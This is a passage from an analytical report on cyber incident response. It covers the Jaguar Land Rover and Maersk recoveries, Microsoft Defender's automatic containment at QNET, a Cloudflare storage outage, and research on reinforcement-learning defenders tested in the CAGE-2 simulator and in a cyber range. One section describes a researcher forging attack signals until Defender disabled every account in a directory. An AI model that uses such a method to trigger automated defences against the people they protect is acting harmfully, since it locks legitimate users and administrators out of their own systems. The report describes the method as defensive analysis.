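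The arithmetic is quick, but estimating the risk takes time, and JLR had several reasons to find it hard. If the attackers had been inside for months, they could have created spare accounts and backdoors. According to Muncaster, the *New York Times* also reported that a Jordanian hacker known as Rey had separately broken into part of the network, in which case removing all traces of one intruder would not have removed the other.

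Months of access also make backups harder to trust, which can lengthen the recovery. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns in *Mitigating malware and ransomware attacks* that ransomware may have spread to the backups before anybody discovers it. It tells victims to connect backups only to devices they know are clean, and to scan them before restoring files. The wholesaler's attacker arrived at 02:00 on Monday, so Sunday's backup was safe. A company whose intruder arrived in May can restore April's backup, which is clean but months out of date, or August's, which is current but needs a thorough search. JLR's statements do not mention backups, so it is unclear how much checking them slowed the company.

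JLR also had to verify its staff's identities. Palmer (2026), in *Infosecurity Europe*, reports that Shrestha first checked whether attackers had compromised Microsoft 365, which his team needed for email and messaging. He then had 30,000 people come on site to reset their passwords and their second proof of identity, because an attacker in control of an account could have chosen the new password in a remote reset. Shrestha had found no sign that attackers had compromised the identity system, but he ordered the resets to be certain. Software can schedule such resets, but staff still have to attend in person. At five minutes each across fifty desks, 30,000 resets would take 50 hours, or more than six working days.

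Making sure the attackers had gone was probably the main limit on JLR's recovery in the first three or four weeks. The evidence is JLR's own explanations, and a company has reasons to present a slow recovery as a careful one. The main alternative explanation is technical difficulty. Claims Journal's *Jaguar Land Rover Bailout Shows Rising Cost of Cybercrime* (2025) reports that JLR had modelled new systems on those it inherited from Ford, its previous owner, which left a complicated set of overlapping systems. Such a network takes longer to search and to rebuild.

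### Restarting in the right order

On 25 September, before it restarted car production, JLR restored its first systems, which processed invoices, supplied spare parts to dealers and handled the finance for selling vehicles. They brought in cash and let JLR pay its suppliers, who had lost their orders and were also waiting for payment on old invoices.

JLR has nearly a thousand direct suppliers and thousands of indirect ones, according to the Cyber Monitoring Centre. The Record's *Jaguar Land Rover cyberattack cost $2.5 billion, says monitoring group* reports that the shutdown threatened to bankrupt companies in the supply chain. Some suppliers cut pay or laid off staff, and at least one owner took out a personally backed loan to keep the business going. JLR paid some invoices by hand. In October it began paying the suppliers it needed for the restart soon after it placed each order, up to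 120 days earlier than usual. The British government provided a £1.5 billion support package, according to The Star's *Inside the US$2.5bil cyberattack that shut down Jaguar Land Rover* (2026).

An AI planner that minimises only the time until every system works gives no priority to invoicing. It scores two restart orders equally if they take the same total time, even if only one keeps a supplier solvent. To choose as JLR did, it would need an estimate of how much the business loses each day that each system is down.

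JLR planned to restart its factories in stages. On 29 September it announced that some manufacturing would resume within days, and Car Dealer (2025) reported that staff at the Wolverhampton engine plant were back for testing on 6 October. The plan that JLR (2025) published the next day began with engines, batteries, body panel pressing, the body and paint shops, and the logistics centre that supplies parts to factories around the world. Assembly in Slovakia and at Solihull followed, because assembly lines need engines, panels and parts. The Independent's *Jaguar Land Rover resumes vehicle production following cyberattack* (2025) reported that JLR aimed to have all its factories operating by the end of the following week, about 47 days after the attack.

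### Where faster decisions could have helped

The stages overlapped in both incidents, so they cannot be added up to a total.

| Stage | Maersk | JLR |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | screens went black on 27 June | reportedly months after the first access |
| Containment | came after the worm had reached over 120 countries | shutdown within 2 days |
| Eviction | part of reinstalling the machines | investigation still running on day 23 |
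| Restoration | 10 days (Snabe) or 5 weeks (Deloitte) | first systems on day 25, first factories on day 38 |
| Checking | largely unnecessary for machines with a clean build | alongside the investigation, with factory tests on day 36 |

Faster software could have helped most at detection. If the reports about JLR are right, a system that detected the intruders in the summer would have given the company weeks or months to remove them before they did any damage. The system would have had to pick up something odd in the telemetry, since no alert was waiting for a decision. The signs were harder to spot at Maersk because, as Business Knowledge reports, NotPetya spread through a compromised software update, and a company's machines are set up to accept updates.

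During containment, which machines are saved matters more than how many. Maersk rebuilt 4,500 PCs a day, so saving 9,000 would have shortened the rebuild by two days, and only if the rest of the company was waiting for PCs. Isolating one domain controller in time could have spared Maersk the search for a surviving copy of its directory. Software that can isolate only a few machines before a worm reaches them should start with the domain controllers or, better, keep one permanently out of reach.

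Software that reads logs quickly might have saved JLR time in evicting the attackers and checking its systems, because each day of investigation would have removed more doubt. An AI system that searched thousands of machines for the attackers' tools in a day could have brought the restart forward by more than faster decisions about what to do next. This would have worked only if JLR still had the logs from the month of the break-in.

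Restoring Maersk's systems was mostly physical, repetitive work. Software could have helped mainly by copying clean installations to many machines at once and by working out the order of dependencies among 2,500 applications. At JLR, production would not have returned to normal immediately even if the computers had worked perfectly. The Cyber Monitoring Centre points out that JLR took several weeks to return to full output after the COVID shutdowns, when it had no attacker to remove or network to rebuild.

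The Centre's cost estimate depends heavily on the gradual return to full production. In October 2025 it put the total damage to the British economy at £1.9 billion, with a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, and counted more than 5,000 affected organisations. It assumed that JLR's output would rise linearly from 8 October to full production in early January 2026. On that assumption, the five-week stop cost JLR's British factories about £540 million and the gradual restart about £675 million, before counting any lost production made up later.

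## Containment without asking a person: Microsoft's attack disruption, and an outage at Cloudflare

JLR shut down its systems within two days of the attack, and the shutdown halted car production. Containment was much quicker and narrower at QNET, a direct-selling company with a small SOC, in a case Microsoft published in August 2026. Microsoft Defender, the security software on QNET's machines, cut one infected computer off the network 128 seconds after first detecting an attack, without anyone at QNET approving the step.

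Microsoft calls this feature automatic attack disruption. In February 2025, a containment action that was too broad caused an outage at Cloudflare, a company that hosts and protects websites. A person chose that action, but software could make the same mistake.

### From separate alerts to one verdict

Defender collects signals from staff computers, accounts, email and cloud applications. Microsoft sells separate products for these areas and warns in its documentation that a company needs the right one both to detect an attack and to act on it.

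Freitas and Gharib (2024), in *Web Scale Graph Mining for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, describe how Microsoft, their employer, combines the alerts. Two alerts belong to the same incident if they share a piece of evidence, such as a file or an internet address. For example, an odd email and an odd command on a laptop may each be harmless. If the same file appears in the alerts for both, Defender treats them as one incident, because together they are stronger evidence of an attack than either is alone.

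Their system, TITAN, also uses what other customers have seen. It links organisations, incidents, alerts and pieces of evidence in one network and gives each a score from 0 (harmless) to 1 (malicious), with 0.5 for unknown. It then repeatedly replaces each uncertain score with the weighted average of its neighbours' scores. Scores of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1 stay fixed. An unknown internet address with equally weighted links to three alerts scored 1 and one scored 0.5 would get 0.875 in the first round.

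The links lose weight with time because criminals change their equipment. In the published settings, a link to an internet address loses all its weight over 12 hours, while a link to a file's fingerprint keeps its full weight for a week. TITAN recalculates its scores once an hour, which is too slow to judge a new attack within two minutes, but the scores provide background. If criminals used a server against another company in the morning, it may already have a bad score when it appears at QNET in the afternoon.

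This design can also spread errors. TITAN gives a score of 1 to any alert that led to an automatic containment. A mistaken containment could therefore raise the scores of linked files and addresses, even at other companies, until the alert drops out of the network a week later.

Defender acts only when its confidence passes a threshold. According to CyberExperts (2026), Microsoft keeps that threshold at 99% precision, so 99 of every 100 containments should respond to a real attack.

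### What the software does to an account or a machine

Defender can disable a suspicious account or contain it. According to Appel, who blogs about Microsoft's security products, containing an account makes other machines running Defender block the kinds of connection that attackers use to move around a network. Containment may also end the account's open sessions.

Until May 2026, the automatic action against a machine worked in much the same way. trackr.live's *Defender’s Auto-Isolate Preview* explains that neighbouring machines with Defender blocked communication with the suspect machine. The new action, isolation, takes effect on the compromised machine itself and blocks most of its traffic, including traffic to the attacker's server. VPNCentral's *Microsoft Defender can now automatically isolate compromised devices during active attacks* reports that the machine stays connected to Defender,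 so analysts can still examine it.

Defender automatically isolates only workstations, and only for a set time, according to CyberExperts. On critical systems, it adapts containment to the machine's role to keep essential functions working, as Petri's *Microsoft Defender XDR Boosts Security with New AI Attack Disruption Capabilities* describes. The furniture wholesaler's 06:00 alert came from its file server, which Defender could not have isolated automatically. Defender could have contained the bookkeeper's account at 06:02, but that would have stopped the attacker only if they had not yet found the administrator's password.

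In RunAs Radio's *Automatic Attack Disruption with Liz Tesch* (2026), Microsoft architect Liz Tesch discusses another Microsoft feature, predictive shielding, which blocks moves that attackers often make after being noticed. These include restarting machines in safe mode and changing Group Policy, the settings that administrators push to every Windows computer in a company. Blocking those changes presumably hinders the company's own administrators too.

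### 128 seconds at QNET

The attack began when an employee opened a malicious file, which started a standard Windows component that attackers often misuse. This component contacted the attacker's server to fetch a second program (Antipov, 2026, *128 секунд до катастрофы. Microsoft Defender остановил вымогателей в последний момент*). Cyber Security News gives the times.

| Time (UTC) | Seconds since detection | Event |
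|---|---|---|
| 09:23:20 | 0 | two independent detections |
| 09:25:02 | 102 | verdict: an attack is running on one machine, with no sign of spread |
| 09:25:16 | 116 | isolation starts |
| 09:25:28 | 128 | isolation complete |

Reaching a verdict took 102 of the 128 seconds, or about 80%, and cutting the connection took 12. Defender could have acted sooner only by deciding on less evidence.

The 128 seconds are counted from the first detection, not from the start of the attack. Microsoft lists the opening of the file in an entry that covers 08:30 to 09:22, so the attacker may have had between three and a half and 55 minutes before the isolation. The detection was early enough, because the second program never arrived and the attack did not spread. Microsoft says that Defender stopped ransomware, but without the second program this is probably a judgement about where the attack was heading.

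An analyst joined after the isolation and received a finished timeline. Ben Bredenkamp, chief information officer of QNET's parent company, QI Group, says in Microsoft's post that his team can now focus on finding the cause and repairing the damage. The post is publicity for the product, and CyberExperts points out that such a case shows the product at its best. A two-minute response to an early alert will usually be in time against an attacker who moves 29 minutes after first access, CrowdStrike's average, but not against the fastest one, who needed 27 seconds.

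### What 99% precision leaves out

Automatic action wastes little time when precision is high. Isolating the wholesaler's file server at every alert would have wasted four hours per real attack. At 99% precision, there is one false containment for every 99 correct ones, so the loss falls to about 36 seconds per real attack.

But precision counts only the cases in which the software acted. A product that contained one attack in ten and ignored the rest could still reach 99% precision. A buyer would also need to know its recall, the share of real attacks that it contains. Freitas and Gharib do not give this figure for attack disruption.

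They do test TITAN's scores for single items, such as files and internet addresses, in 12 regions. TITAN classified between 76% and 96% of items correctly, averaged over malicious and harmless items. A bad score for one address is therefore weak evidence, and the 99% presumably depends on combining several signals.

Their other results don't include baselines. With TITAN, the share of incidents that Defender stops automatically rose by 21%. If that increase is relative, the share could have risen from 10% to about 12%, or from 50% to about 60%. The average time to disrupt an attack fell by a factor of 1.9, which could mean from four minutes to about two minutes, or from four hours to about two hours.

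Microsoft has not published a count of false containments either, but its other numbers allow a rough estimate. Cyber Security News' *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint Contained 120,000 & Saved 180,000 Devices From Cyberattack* reports that Defender contained 120,000 accounts in six months. If 1% of those were mistakes, it would have locked out about 1,200 innocent users, or 200 a month. Most of the hundreds of thousands of organisations using the system would never see a mistaken lockout.

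The 99% figure is based on customers' feedback and on reviews of thousands of incidents by Microsoft's own experts. No independent tester appears to have checked it. Customers' feedback can be wrong in either direction. If a technician finds nothing on an isolated laptop, the alert may have been false, or the software may have acted before the attacker left any traces.

A second Microsoft system, Copilot Guided Response, recommends steps for triage, investigation and repair but leaves the decision to the analyst. *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (2024) reports that 89% of users' responses to its recommendations were positive. That is useful for advice, because an analyst can ignore a poor suggestion in seconds, but automatic action needs much more accuracy. If software carried out every suggestion without asking, and each dismissal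 marked a real mistake, it would be wrong 11 times as often as attack disruption.

### Fixed playbooks and confidential thresholds

Companies automated containment long before this, using orchestration software that runs playbooks written by an administrator. A playbook might isolate a machine and open a ticket whenever the antivirus program reports ransomware. The software carries out the same steps every time.

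Defender's final step is just as fixed. At QNET it ran a playbook called IsolateDevice, which does what an analyst would otherwise do by hand. But Defender's trigger combines many signals and draws on attacks at other companies. A playbook that starts on a single alert runs on every false alarm that alert raises, and it does nothing about an attack its author did not foresee.

The owner of a written rule can read it, test it and know in advance when it will trigger. Defender's customers cannot do this, because Freitas and Gharib keep the exact weights behind the scores confidential. This makes it harder for criminals to stay just below the threshold, but also harder for a hospital, for example, to find out which unusual but legitimate activity would get its computers isolated.

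Customers mainly control where the software may act. Microsoft recommends full automation for every group of devices. Its "semi" setting still allows attack disruption without a person's approval. To exclude a group of machines, an administrator must choose "no automated response", which Microsoft advises against for more than a few devices. Administrators can also exclude named accounts, but Microsoft advises against that too. The software will not automatically contain an attacker who takes over an excluded account.

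Two automatic systems can also work against each other. Microsoft's documentation gives the example of a company whose software regularly checks that all current employees have working accounts. During an attack, that software could re-enable an account that Defender had just disabled.

### One phishing report and 59 minutes without storage

On 6 February 2025, a Cloudflare employee was handling a routine complaint about a phishing page, a fake page that tricks people into giving away passwords. The page was stored on R2, Cloudflare's file storage service for customers. The employee should have blocked that page or the storage area that held it, but instead disabled the R2 Gateway, which handles every request to R2. Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed account the next day.

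All operations on R2 failed for every customer for 59 minutes. Cloudflare's own video and image services depend on R2, so uploads to them failed too.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Minutes of outage used |
|---|---|---|
| 08:12 | employee disables the R2 Gateway | |
| 08:14 | outage begins | 0 |
| 08:17 | first critical alerts | 3 |
| 08:42 | engineers find the cause | 28 |
| 08:46 | they try to switch the gateway back on and fail | 32 |
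| 08:57 | a team with deeper access starts work | 43 |
| 09:09 | engineers redeploy the gateway | 55 |
| 09:13 | outage ends | 59 |

Engineers spent 43 of the 59 minutes finding out what had happened and reaching somebody who could reverse it. The alerts showed that R2 was down but not that a colleague had shut it off, which engineers learned only by going through the service's change history.

Cloudflare attributes the outage to human error and insufficient safeguards, and mainly emphasises the safeguards. The tool for handling complaints let the employee disable a whole product over a complaint about a single page. It did not recognise accounts belonging to Cloudflare's own teams, so it did not block the action against one of them, and no second person had to approve it. Engineers had no direct way to undo the action, and their usual administration tool did not work because it relied on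 R2 itself.

The company then blocked the tool from disabling products in its own accounts, and removed the option from the screen that complaint handlers use until it had better safeguards. It also began limiting unusual shutdowns to a small group of senior staff and requiring a second person's approval for them.

Six weeks later, R2 failed again for a different reason. Engineers were replacing the credentials, or digital keys, that the gateway uses to reach the stored data, and they deployed the new ones incorrectly (Jones, 2025, *Cloudflare incident on March 21, 2025*). For 67 minutes, nothing could be written to R2 and about 35% of attempts to read from it failed. Cloudflare had built safeguards around a different dangerous action, and they could not prevent this error. Replacing keys is also a standard way to evict an attacker, and responders often have to do it in a hurry.

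### The same mistake at software speed

The Cloudflare employee made one wrong choice, but a program that handles complaints could repeat that choice until somebody noticed. Suppose the program processed one complaint per second, and one in a hundred led it to disable a service that Cloudflare needs. The first critical alerts came five minutes after the employee's mistake, by which time the program would have taken 300 actions, three of them harmful. By the time engineers found the cause, after 30 minutes, it would have taken 1,800 actions, 18 of them harmful. The engineers would then have faced several failures at once, which are harder to trace than one.

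This could realistically happen, because companies want to automate this kind of work. On 17 March, between the two outages, Cloudflare (2025) described how it uses threat intelligence to automate reports of phishing. Automation may well prevent some errors, since a program does not get tired or click the wrong button. But a program with a wrong rule for choosing the target will repeat the mistake every time the same situation arises.

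The simplest protection is a limit on the number of actions the program can take. If it had to stop after 50 shutdowns in an hour and call a person, it could do little more harm than a careless employee. But the limit has to fit the task, because a worm like the one that hit Maersk can infect more than 50 machines before anybody answers the phone.

Staged execution means acting on a few targets, checking for damage, and only then continuing. The pause between stages must be longer than damage takes to show. At Cloudflare the shutdown took up to two minutes to take effect, and the critical alerts started three minutes later, so a one-minute pause would have been too short to reveal the damage. With five-minute pauses, a program could take down 1,000 phishing pages in batches of 1, 10, 100 and 889 and wait only 15 minutes in total. That delay is acceptable for phishing pages, but at QNET it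 would have given the attacker seven times as long as Defender did.

The defender can still release changes to the software in stages. Microsoft is introducing a feature that clears malicious commands from a user's clipboard, and *Ignite 2026* (2026) says the rollout to all devices should finish by the end of the year. The feature acts immediately once it is on a machine, but if it deletes something harmless, the fault should show up on some machines before it reaches all of them.

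### Undoing an action in time

A false containment does little harm if somebody can reverse it quickly. Defender labels each incident in which it has acted and shows a banner with the action it took. Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* explains that an operator can then release the device or re-enable the account with a click. Cloudflare's engineers had no such label and no one-click way to undo the action. With both, they might have ended the outage within minutes of the first alert.

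Undoing a containment action must not depend on anything the action has disabled. An isolated computer keeps its connection to Defender, so an analyst can release it remotely. If isolation cut that connection, a technician would have to visit every isolated machine, which a company with staff in many countries could not do quickly.

Reversing the action does not undo all of its effects. R2 lost no stored files, because requests failed before they could change anything. But Cloudflare also delivers activity logs to its customers, and during the outage it lost up to 13.6% of the log data bound for R2. If one of those customers had been under attack that morning, its responders might have permanently lost evidence of the attack.

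Automatic expiry, as with Defender's isolation, limits the damage when nobody notices a false containment. It also frees a machine that is really compromised if nobody cleans it in time. Suppose isolation lasts 24 hours and a company's security staff do not work at weekends. A laptop isolated on Friday evening would be back on the network on Saturday evening with the attacker's program still on it. Isolation should last longer than the staff might take to look at the machine.

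### Attackers who provoke the defence

An attacker can also turn automatic containment against the company it protects. An old example is the rule that locks an account after several wrong passwords. It stops criminals from guessing, but anybody who knows an employee's username can lock that employee out by entering wrong passwords.

A researcher showed that something similar can happen with attack disruption. According to CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026), a paper from the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, warns that under certain conditions an attacker could use the feature to disable all user accounts. daily.dev's summary of the article adds that the researcher imitated the signals of a serious attack until Defender disabled every account in the company's directory, including the administrators'. The paper's term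 for this is "Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption".

The 99% precision does not protect against this. The software may correctly detect an attack and still harm the company, because the attacker has chosen which accounts look compromised. Forged log entries cause a related problem for language models that read logs.

Defender's component for accounts runs by default with the full rights of the domain controller, so an attacker who could not disable a single account directly might get Defender to disable all of them by imitating attacks from every account. Whether such an attacker would already have done great damage depends on how much access the imitation requires.

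According to daily.dev, Microsoft advises keeping the feature on and adjusting it for each group of devices instead of opting out. This seems sensible for isolation, but the demonstrated attack disables accounts, which device settings may not protect. A company can exclude an emergency administrator account that nobody uses day to day and keep its password in a safe. Any login with that account should set off an alarm.

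Limiting the number of accounts the software can disable would also help. If the wholesaler's software could lock at most five accounts an hour without approval, a provoked outage would affect five of forty employees. But an attacker who knew the limit could use it up on five decoy accounts and then continue with a sixth. The software should therefore call a person as soon as it reaches the limit, and reserve part of the limit for the most powerful accounts.

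Re-enabling each account takes one click, but after an attacker provokes an outage, the company cannot tell which accounts the attacker controls. Switching them all back on could let the attacker in again. JLR faced the same uncertainty and resolved it slowly, by resetting passwords in person.

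## Agents trained in simulation: the CAGE-2 challenge and a cyber range

Microsoft keeps the calculation behind Defender's threshold confidential, but academic researchers publish theirs. They treat incident response as a series of decisions under uncertainty, calculate how sure a defender (a person or program) should be before acting, and train software agents in simulated networks that they can attack thousands of times. The best agents do very well in their own simulator. But when Swedish researchers moved agents from a simulator to a network of 37 emulated machines in 2026, doing nothing often gave better results than letting the agents respond.

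### From alerts to a probability

The usual model is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). At each time step, the network is in some state, such as "the attacker controls the file server but not the account server". The defender cannot see the state, only observations such as alerts. It then chooses an action, such as isolating a machine, and receives a penalty for any damage and disruption. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the network got there.

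The defender works with a belief instead of the state itself, and this belief gives a probability to each possible state. After each step, the defender updates the belief by Bayes' rule, which shifts probability towards the states that make the latest observation more likely.

Suppose the wholesaler's file server has a 1% chance of being compromised. In each step, its monitoring software has a 90% chance of raising an alert if the attacker is there and a 5% chance if not. Among 10,000 such servers, 100 would be compromised, and 90 of those would raise an alert, as would 495 of the 9,900 clean servers. Since 90 of the 585 alerts come from compromised servers, one alert raises the belief that the server is compromised from 1% to about 15%.

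Further alerts are easier to account for using odds. An alert is 18 times as likely on a compromised server as on a clean one, so each independent alert multiplies the odds of compromise by 18. The odds start at 1 to 99 and rise to 18 to 99 after one alert (a probability of 15%), 324 to 99 after two (77%) and 5,832 to 99 after three (98%).

A step without an alert lowers the belief that the server is compromised, because this happens 10% of the time on a compromised server and 95% of the time on an uncompromised one. After two alerts, one such step brings the belief down from 77% to 26%. A full update would also allow for the chance that an attacker breaks in between two steps.

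### How sure is sure enough

Suppose isolating a clean server wastes one hour of work and leaving a compromised one connected loses four. If the defender believes there is a 15% chance that the server is compromised, isolating it wastes an expected 51 minutes and leaving it connected loses 37, so the defender should leave it connected. After a second alert, isolating it wastes an expected 14 minutes and leaving it connected loses about three hours, so the defender should isolate it. The expected losses are equal when the chance of compromise is 20%.

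In general, the threshold is the loss from a wrong isolation divided by the sum of the two losses. If the whole company depends on the server and a wrong isolation loses 20 hours, the threshold is 20/24, or 83%, and the defender needs three alerts. The 5% threshold for Jaguar Land Rover's shutdown came from the same formula.

This rule assumes that the defender must decide now, but in practice the defender can usually wait for the next observation. For example, the server at a belief of 26% is above the 20% threshold. Isolating it at once wastes an expected 45 minutes, while waiting one more step and isolating it only if another alert arrives wastes about 8. Waiting is therefore better unless the delay would let a real attacker do more than about two hours and twenty minutes of extra damage, as ransomware might.

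Optimal stopping is the mathematics of choosing the best moment to act. *Learning Intrusion Prevention Policies through Optimal Stopping* (2021), an early application to network defence, shows that when only one defensive action is available, an optimal strategy is to act once the probability of an intrusion exceeds a fixed threshold. *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping* (Hammar and Stadler, 2021) extends this result to several actions taken in a fixed order. Each action has its own threshold, which is never lower than the previous one. The proof for several actions also requires that higher alert counts be stronger evidence of an intrusion.

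The test used an emulated company network with 31 components. The defender could revoke user certificates, then block suspicious internet addresses, and finally block all outside traffic, which would also cut off customers. The program learned the thresholds from 10,000 simulated episodes in about four hours. It prevented nearly all the intrusions and rarely acted before one had started. It did much better than a rule that acted on every alert, and better than Snort, a widely used intrusion-prevention program.

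Results in the emulated network were slightly worse than in the simulator. The learned strategies also acted too early more often against the two more skilled attackers, whose alerts mostly looked like those of a normal day. Hammar and Stadler say two simplifications limit the practical use of their results. The attacker follows a script whatever the defender does, and the program learns when to act but not which action to take.

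### Alerts that share a cause

The jump from 15% to 98% in three alerts depends on the alerts being independent. Suppose a technician's backup job sets off the alarm, and a false alarm in one step raises the chance of another in the next step from 5% to 50%. A second alert is then only 1.8 times as likely on a compromised server as on a clean one. The estimated probability that the server is compromised is then 25% after two alerts and 37% after three.

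A program that wrongly assumed the alerts were independent would calculate a 98% probability of compromise and isolate the server, although the server would be clean in 63% of such cases. If a wrong isolation wasted 20 hours, the correct calculation would require seven alerts in a row instead of three. If the backup job repeated its false alarm as reliably as an attacker sets off real ones, further alerts would add no information and the probability would stay at 15%.

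Hammar and Stadler assume that the number of alerts in each half-minute step depends only on whether an intrusion is under way. Their estimates of those numbers, based on 21,000 steps of measurements, describe the average step well but not false alarms that come in runs.

### The CAGE-2 network and its scoring

CAGE-2 is the benchmark researchers have used most to compare automated defenders. It is one of a series of public challenges built on CybORG, an open-source network simulator. According to *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023), the series is meant to encourage research on defenders trained by reinforcement learning. In this method, an agent plays through many simulated attacks and learns to favour the actions that led to better scores.

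In *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model*, Le and Stadler (2025) reconstructed the rules of CAGE-2 from its source code. Their version of the network has 11 machines in three parts: staff computers, enterprise servers and an operational section with the server that the attacker wants to shut down. The attacker finds machines, scans them, exploits a weakness, gains full control and then interrupts the service. Of the two scripted attackers, B-line knows the layout and goes straight to the target, while Meander tries to take over each machine it encounters on the way.

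The defender can analyse a machine for signs of an attacker, set up a decoy service, remove malware or restore the machine to a clean state. Removing malware fails if the attacker already has full control. Restoring always works, but it also deletes the decoys on that machine.

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Defender restores a machine | −1 each time |
| Attacker has access to a staff computer | −0.1 per step |
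| Attacker has access to an enterprise or operational machine | −1 per step |
| Attacker interrupts the main operational server | −10 per step |

The scoring implies thresholds like the ones above. If an attacker would otherwise hold an enterprise server for ten more steps, restoring it is worthwhile once the estimated probability of compromise exceeds 10%. Ten steps on a staff computer lose the defender only one point, so restoring that machine is worthwhile mainly to stop the attacker from moving to other machines.

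CAGE-2 therefore tests how well a method makes decisions under uncertainty. It cannot show whether the method would shorten a real recovery like Maersk's or Jaguar Land Rover's, because restoring any machine in the simulation takes one step and carries a one-point penalty.

### Reinforcement learning, tree search and causal models

Le and Stadler count around 10³⁹ possible states even in this small network, far too many to compute an exact belief. The common solution is a particle filter, which keeps a limited set of guesses about the state. At each step, the program simulates its last action on one guess after another and keeps the results that produce the same alerts as the real network. If the attacker controls the file server in 30% of the guesses it keeps, its belief that the attacker controls that server is 30%.

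Cardiff, the top entry on the challenge's leaderboard, uses Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a popular form of reinforcement learning that limits how much the agent's strategy can change in each round of training. Once trained, the agent chooses its actions almost instantly.

Hammar, Dhir and Stadler (2024) used search instead of training in *Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using Causal Modeling and Tree Search*. Their program simulates many possible sequences of actions from its current belief about the network, then takes the most promising next step. A causal model, which records what affects what in the network, rules out pointless actions, such as removing malware from a machine that is probably clean. This cut the search tree by 90% to 95%. With 30 seconds of search per decision, the program lost about 13 points against B-line over 100 steps, while the same search without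 the causal model lost 30.

Hammar, Li and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison in *Adaptive Network Security Policies via Belief Aggregation and Rollout*. Their own method, a form of lookahead planning, prepares a rough strategy in advance and, before each decision, simulates what would follow from each candidate action. To make the preparation manageable, it reduces the state to the attacker's location, the attacker's target and the decoys. The table gives the average points each method lost to B-line over 100 steps, with every method using a particle filter.

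| Method | Preparation | Time per decision | Points lost | Points lost if decoys stop working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose PPO | 1,000 minutes | 0.01 seconds | 119 | 326 |
| Cardiff | 300 minutes | 0.01 seconds | 13.3 | 56.5 |
| Tree search | none | 30 seconds | 29.5 | 53.2 |
| Tree search with causal model | none | 30 seconds | 13.3 | 38.7 |
| Lookahead with prepared strategy | 8.5 minutes | 15 seconds | 13.2 | 37.9 |

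The three best methods all lose about 13 points in the standard version, but they differ when the network changes. In the last column, the decoys become useless after step 20, as they might if the attacker had learned to recognise them. Every method loses more, but the two that plan during the attack lose about a third less than Cardiff. Hammar, Dhir and Stadler had already found that Cardiff's loss rose from about 14 points to 429 when they rearranged the staff and enterprise networks. They report that the change did not affect their own program, but they give it an identical score for both layouts, so they may not have tested it separately.

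Hammar, Li and colleagues found the same weakness on a testbed of eight virtual servers under real attacks. When they started extra background programs that changed the pattern of alerts, the average cost of the PPO strategy rose from about 20 to 50, while the cost of lookahead planning stayed near 20. Lookahead adapted in 19 seconds, while PPO needed more than 30 minutes of retraining. They also measured "time-to-recovery", which they define as the time from compromise to the start of recovery. This is closer to response time, because a method that starts restoring a server sooner scores better even if the restoration takes just as long.

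With planning, each decision took 19 seconds at the best settings on the testbed. That fits within the testbed's 30-second steps but would be slow against an attacker who needs 27 seconds to reach a second machine.

Cardiff's leaderboard score dates from the first years of the CAGE-2 challenge, and the causal tree search from 2024. In September 2025, Le and Stadler combined PPO with a particle filter. Their agent lost 12.8 points against B-line and 11.6 against Meander, compared with Cardiff's published losses of 13.8 and 16.6. The improvement is clear against Meander, but against B-line it is small compared with the variation between episodes.

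The newest CAGE-2 result, from October 2026, is *Ask the Expert* (Martinez, Satyam and colleagues, 2026). During PPO training, a language model occasionally recommended how to treat particular machines, and the agent earned a small bonus for following the advice. The finished agent runs without the language model, so it decides quickly. It lost 17.9 points against the B-line attacker and 28.6 against Meander, compared with 21.5 and 30.4 for PPO without the advice. The advice helped most early in training. The final scores are worse than the best scores in earlier work.

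Results also depend heavily on the training set-up. The figure for PPO without a coach is 21.5 here and 119 in the 2025 comparison, although both teams used the same software library, attacker and episode length. The simulator may account for some differences between papers, since *CybORG++* (2024) offers a debugged version of it.

### What a simulator score can hide

*What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) audits the fourth challenge, in which a team of agents defends a larger network. The simulator ignores an order to an agent that is still busy with its last action, but it deducts a point anyway if the order is to restore a machine. The published reward tables do not mention the penalty for restoring, which accounts for 41% of the points lost by KEEP, one of the two standard defenders. An agent can therefore look worse at defence because it sends orders at the wrong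 moment.

The scores also vary by chance. Rice and colleagues found that the scores of two identical copies of a defender could differ by up to 14.9 points on the same set of 100 attacks, while the gap between first and second place on the leaderboard was 4.65. When they made the scripted attacker escalate faster and concentrate on causing damage, KEEP's average loss rose from 187 points to 1,116. They know of no defender in production use that learned its responses by reinforcement learning.

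### Moving agents to a network of 37 machines

A simulator like CybORG tracks only abstract facts, such as which machines the attacker controls. A cyber range runs real operating systems on virtual machines, and real attack tools can break into them. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026), Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues trained agents in a simulator and tested them in a range run by the Swedish Defence Research Agency.

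They described the network in a language for modelling attacks, which specifies the types of machine, account and connection, and which attack steps make others possible. A simulator turned this description into a game, and a reinforcement-learning program called Vejde played it for 2 million steps against varied attackers on varied networks. The same number of steps in the range, at one every 30 seconds, would have taken almost two years. Vejde processes the network as a graph of connected items, so adding or removing a machine does not require retraining.

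The researchers trained two versions. One always received accurate information about the attacker's steps. The other trained with noise, meaning the simulator hid 1% of real attack steps and reported false ones at the same rate. Neither was trained further in the range.

In the range, monitoring software collected alerts from the machines, and a translation program matched them to 11 kinds of attack step. Every 30 seconds, if there was anything new, the agent could wait, power off a machine or block its traffic to other parts of the network. It could not turn a machine back on.

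The attacker was Lore, a tool that chooses its own attack steps using rules and machine-learning models. Each session lasted two hours, about the time Lore needed to reach its goals without a defender. In its "guided" setting, Lore kept to the fastest path to the payroll server. In its "exploratory" setting, it chose targets more randomly and had more kinds of attack available.

At every step, the scoring added a penalty for the attacker's access to a penalty for the defender's countermeasures. The penalty was 7 points per step for an attacker on the payroll server, 5 for powering that server off, and 2.5 for blocking its outside traffic. Powering it off in advance therefore lowers the expected penalty only if the attacker would otherwise take it with a probability above 71%, unless this also protects other machines. The penalty for a false alarm continues until the end, so powering off one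 staff computer by mistake ten minutes into the session adds 5 points for each of the remaining 220 steps, or 1,100 points in total.

### Doing nothing as a competitor

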